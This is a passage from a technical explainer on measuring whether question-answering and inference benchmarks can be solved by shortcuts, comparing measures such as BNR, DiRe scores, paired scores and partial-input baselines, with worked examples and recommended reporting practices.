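Accuracy is 3/4 both with the full text and without the bridge sentences. Removing them made the model get Q2 wrong, but it happened to get Q4 right, so the gap is zero even though the bridge sentences made a difference.

Such gains also hide losses. When Tao and colleagues removed random fifths of the long documents in LongBench v2, between 8% and 13% of the right answers became wrong. Wrong answers that became right offset 3.7 to 6.7 points of the resulting loss in accuracy.

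*XHotpotQA* (2026), a benchmark whose questions and evidence can be in different languages, defines a stricter gap called the complete-chain gain. This is the score with both supporting paragraphs minus the best score with only one of them or neither. For the four questions, this gain is also at most zero, because Q4 still cancels Q2.

BNR and the DiRe score avoid this by comparing results question by question. BNR ignores Q4, which the model got wrong with the full text, and averages the share of removals that made it fail on the others:

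$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{2} + 1 + 0\right) = \frac{1}{2}$$

The model's DiRe score is the share of questions it gets right both with the full text and on the probe. The probe takes whichever of the model's two answers from the cut texts it is more confident in. If the model is more confident in the right answer, Q1 and Q3 count and the score is 2/4. Q2 accounts for the other 1/4 in the model's accuracy with the full text. But if the model is more confident in its wrong answer to Q1, the DiRe score drops to 1/4, even though the table stays the same.

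Both scores also depend on how good the model is. If it had got Q3 wrong with the full text, BNR would rise to 3/4 and the DiRe score would fall to 1/4. The benchmark would look more resistant to shortcuts on both measures, even though the questions were the same and the model was worse. Neither score means much without the model's accuracy on the full text.

### Credit for noticing a gap

Much like the sufficiency test on HotpotQA, a paired score gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly with the full text and reports that the answer is missing from each cut version. If the model must either answer or report this, only Q2 could earn credit, because the model answered Q1 and Q3 when evidence was missing and got Q4 wrong with the full text. Q2 earns credit, for a paired score of 1/4, if both of its "wrong" entries were reports that the answer was missing. If the model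 said "Esk" either time, the score is 0.

*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded version of this idea. Each question comes with four contexts, which contain no useful evidence, part of the evidence, just enough, and more than enough. "Flip accuracy" is the share of questions for which the model first prefers the right answer to abstaining when the context has just enough evidence. A small model trained only on sufficient contexts had the best ordinary F1 of the four systems compared, but its flip accuracy was zero because it never abstained. A model that always abstained would also score zero. The best system reached 80.7%, but it still preferred the answer in only 71.9% of cases when the context had extra evidence.

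### What each measure needs

Ho and colleagues sort methods for measuring shortcuts in reading comprehension into four groups: misleading data, models trained on incomplete input, intermediate steps, and tests of basic language skills such as negation. The skill tests can show that a model lacks an ability, but not whether a benchmark requires that ability. The table covers the other three groups and measures that remove evidence.

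| Measure | What it needs | What it can establish | What would fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | Marked evidence | That removing evidence lowers accuracy overall | Gains on some questions that hide losses on others |
| BNR | Marked evidence | How often a model's right answers depend on each piece | Memory and repeated facts lower it; confusion over gaps in the text raises it |
| DiRe score of a model | Marked evidence, confidence scores | How much of its score the model can get without connecting facts | Confidence scores that don't track correctness; memory |
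| DiRe score of a benchmark | The same, plus retraining on cut contexts | A score that a model can reach without connecting facts | A weak model, which makes the benchmark look better |
| Paired score | Marked evidence, a way to report gaps, often retraining | Whether a model can tell complete from incomplete evidence | Clues such as text length; contexts wrongly labelled insufficient |
| Partial-input baseline | Usually retraining | That some questions don't need the hidden part | Patterns that appear only in the full input |
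| Edited evidence | Marked evidence, new text and new answers | Whether the answer changes with the text | Clues in the edited wording |
| Drop with misleading passages | Written distractors | That the passages can mislead a model | Confusion unrelated to any shortcut |
| Score on steps | Labelled steps | Whether a model can state the intermediate facts | A model that states the facts but doesn't use them |

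### A failed baseline doesn't clear a benchmark

Much of the work on interpreting partial-input baselines (models that see only part of each input) comes from natural language inference. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. A model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than chance, but on many datasets it does much better.

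Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a low score for a model that sees only part of the input proves little about whether a benchmark resists shortcuts. They added one code letter to each premise and another to each hypothesis in SNLI, a large inference dataset. A with B meant "supports", A with F meant "contradicts", and A with D meant "neither". They chose the other combinations so that no single letter gave away the label. The code therefore doesn't help a model that sees only one sentence, but a model that sees both can get every label from the two letters alone.

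They also found a natural pattern of this kind. A BERT model classified 70.1% of the original SNLI examples correctly from the hypothesis alone, and 74.6% when it was also given the last noun of the premise. The extra noun closed 15% of the gap to a perfect score. In one example, the noun "camera" led the model to label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction of the premise, probably because children near cameras in SNLI are usually smiling.

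The same can happen with multi-sentence questions. Suppose the bridge and answer sentences are always the only two in the text that share a name. A model could look for the shared name and copy the town from the second sentence, ignoring "designed" and "grew up". It would fail whenever either sentence was missing, so its BNR would be 100% and its DiRe score zero. It could even get a perfect paired score by reporting a gap whenever no two sentences shared a name. Only a complete competing path, such as the one from the Corran Lighthouse through Jonas Hale to Esk, would reveal this shortcut. The removal tests should therefore use texts that already contain such paths.

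Filtering a benchmark with partial-input models has the same limitation. Feng and colleagues point to SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark whose wrong options were chosen to fool these and other simple models. BERT, given the full input, then solved it easily.

### A successful baseline doesn't convict a model

A shortcut can exist without a model using it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with 600 edited examples. They chose examples that a partial-input or simple word-counting model had got right, then edited the context so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the context would keep giving the old label. Instead, a RoBERTa model trained on the ordinary data gave the new label about three quarters of the time, though only 42% of the time when the edit changed the label from "neither"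 to "supports". So the model did use the context, but less reliably than its 91% accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples suggests.

Models can also use real skill to succeed with partial input. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes tried to infer the missing question. In a sample from ARC, the question they inferred matched the real one in 83% of the cases where they then chose the right option, and in 9% of those where they didn't. *BenchMarker* therefore flags a question only if models can solve it from the options alone and the question they infer differs from the real one.

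This defence is weaker for multi-sentence questions. A model that infers the content of a missing bridge sentence from the rest of the passage may be reasoning well, but the benchmark still did not require it to read that sentence.

### Is the benchmark or the model responsible?

BNR, the paired score and a model's DiRe score each measure one model on one benchmark. If BNR is low, the questions may have shortcuts, or the model may know a lot. Comparing several models on several benchmarks helps to separate these two explanations.

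In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from inference examples. Models that answered without first reasoning kept between 36% and 72% of their above-chance performance on the MNLI benchmark, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models. Two OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters kept similar shares on MNLI, 68% and 70%, so the benchmark explained much more of the result than model size did.

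MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have memorized it. To check, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected 368 new examples based on text from after 1 September 2026. All eight language models kept more of their performance on the new examples written in MNLI's style than on those written without its best-known clues. Memorization can't explain this difference, because none of the models could have seen either kind. Builders of a multi-hop benchmark could run the same comparison with new articles, writing some questions with weak distractors and others with strong ones.

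### Choices that change the result

The unit matters because removing a whole paragraph may also delete a second mention of the fact, which tends to raise BNR. Researchers can also keep one unit and remove all the others. Kaushik and Lipton did this with the Children's Book Test. One of their models filled in 22.8% of the missing names correctly when given only the last sentence of the story, and 22.6% when given all 20 sentences.

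Researchers learn more from replacing a sentence than from deleting it. If they change the bridge sentence to say that Jonas Hale designed the Harrow Lighthouse, the model's answer should change from Tolm to Esk. A model that relies on memory or on the answer sentence alone should still answer Tolm. But someone has to write each new sentence and check that the new answer is correct.

Deleting a sentence is an especially uninformative test for yes/no questions. *SELD* (2026), a study of evidence lost when software shortens a text, describes a question about whether Herbert Lang and Jason Goss were born in the same place. The answer is no. Deleting the sentence about Lang's birthplace made the right answer only very slightly less likely, and had far less effect than deleting an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Two people picked at random were probably born in different places, so "no"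 is a good guess without any evidence.

Chance therefore has to be part of the calculation. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compute the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{cut}} - c}{s_{\text{full}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{full}}$ and $s_{\text{cut}}$ are the scores with the full and the cut input, and $c$ is the chance score. If accuracy on two-option questions falls from 90% to 70%, the model keeps 78% of its raw score but only half of its advantage over guessing.

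Models without evidence tend to give the same answer repeatedly, so the chance score isn't always one divided by the number of options. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) reports that a text classifier gave the same answer to a three-way question for 90.7% of documents that contained no evidence. Its accuracy without evidence was 21% on that question, instead of the expected 33%, and 42% on another three-way question. Correcting for a preferred answer can change the conclusion. In the noun test, DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared to keep 22% of its above-chance performance on MNLI before the correction and 49% after it.

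Guessing can still get some span questions right, even though they have no fixed list of options. Sen and Saffari, in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, tested a program that returns the first person in the text for "who", the first date for "when", and so on. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes some unanswerable questions, the program's F1 was 30.0, compared with 75.6 for BERT. On NewsQA, which has much longer articles, the program's F1 was 11.3.

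Guessing also puts a ceiling on BNR. Imagine a perfect reader who guesses among $k$ equally plausible towns when the bridge is missing, and always fails when the answer sentence is missing. This reader's BNR is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) + 1\right] = 1 - \frac{1}{2k}$$

The best possible BNR is 75% with two towns and 87.5% with four. A BNR of 75% could therefore be as high as possible on one benchmark and a sign of shortcuts on another.

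Duplicate evidence lowers BNR even if the model depends completely on the text. *Load-Bearing Context* shows how to look for duplicates before running any model. In each of its 53 puzzles, the solver translates from an unfamiliar language using a set of example sentences. For each example, a program counts the questions that need a word found only in that example. In 46 puzzles, at least one example had such a word, while in the other seven, deleting any single example would not remove every occurrence of a needed word. The program can't tell when a related form of the word would be enough. A similar search in a reading benchmark would miss paraphrases and flag harmless repetitions of a name, so people would need to check a sample.

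Small samples are a particular problem for BNR because it leaves out every question the model gets wrong. In the HotpotQA audit by Tao and colleagues, each model answered about 240 of 300 questions correctly, so a BNR near 17% has a margin of error of up to about 5 points. With only 30 correct answers, the margin could be 13 points. Removals from the same question are also related, so the margin should be based on the number of questions. Tao and colleagues do this for MuSiQue by resampling whole questions with all their removals.

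### What a benchmark paper should report

Kaushik and Lipton suspected that papers introducing datasets have a better chance of acceptance if they leave out unfavorable baselines. A short standard list would make such omissions easier to spot. The paired score can stay off it, since declining to answer is a separate ability that many benchmarks don't set out to test. Four sets of figures seem to be the minimum, each with the number of questions, a margin of error and the names of the models:

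1. Scores with the full text, for people and for strong current models. If people do badly, the questions or answer keys may be faulty. If a model does badly, its BNR covers only a small and probably unusual part of the benchmark.
2. The same models' scores with the question alone. These show how much the models can answer from memory or by guessing. For Q3, this test would help to distinguish a remembered answer from one that the model found elsewhere in the text.
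3. The number of answers that stay right, become wrong and become right when each kind of evidence is missing, with the same counts for an equal amount of unneeded text. Without the bridge sentences, two of the four answers stay right, one becomes wrong and one becomes right. Separate counts for bridge and answer sentences help to distinguish shortcuts from memory, and the counts for unneeded text show how much harm comes from deletion itself. For two-hop questions, readers can also work out BNR from them. In the example, the model loses 1/3 of its right answers without the bridge and 2/3 without the answer sentence, which averages to 1/2.
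4. The score of a strong model trained on contexts with a piece of evidence missing. The benchmark's own DiRe score is one example. This is the most direct estimate of how far a system could get without connecting the facts, because the model can learn whatever shortcuts remain.
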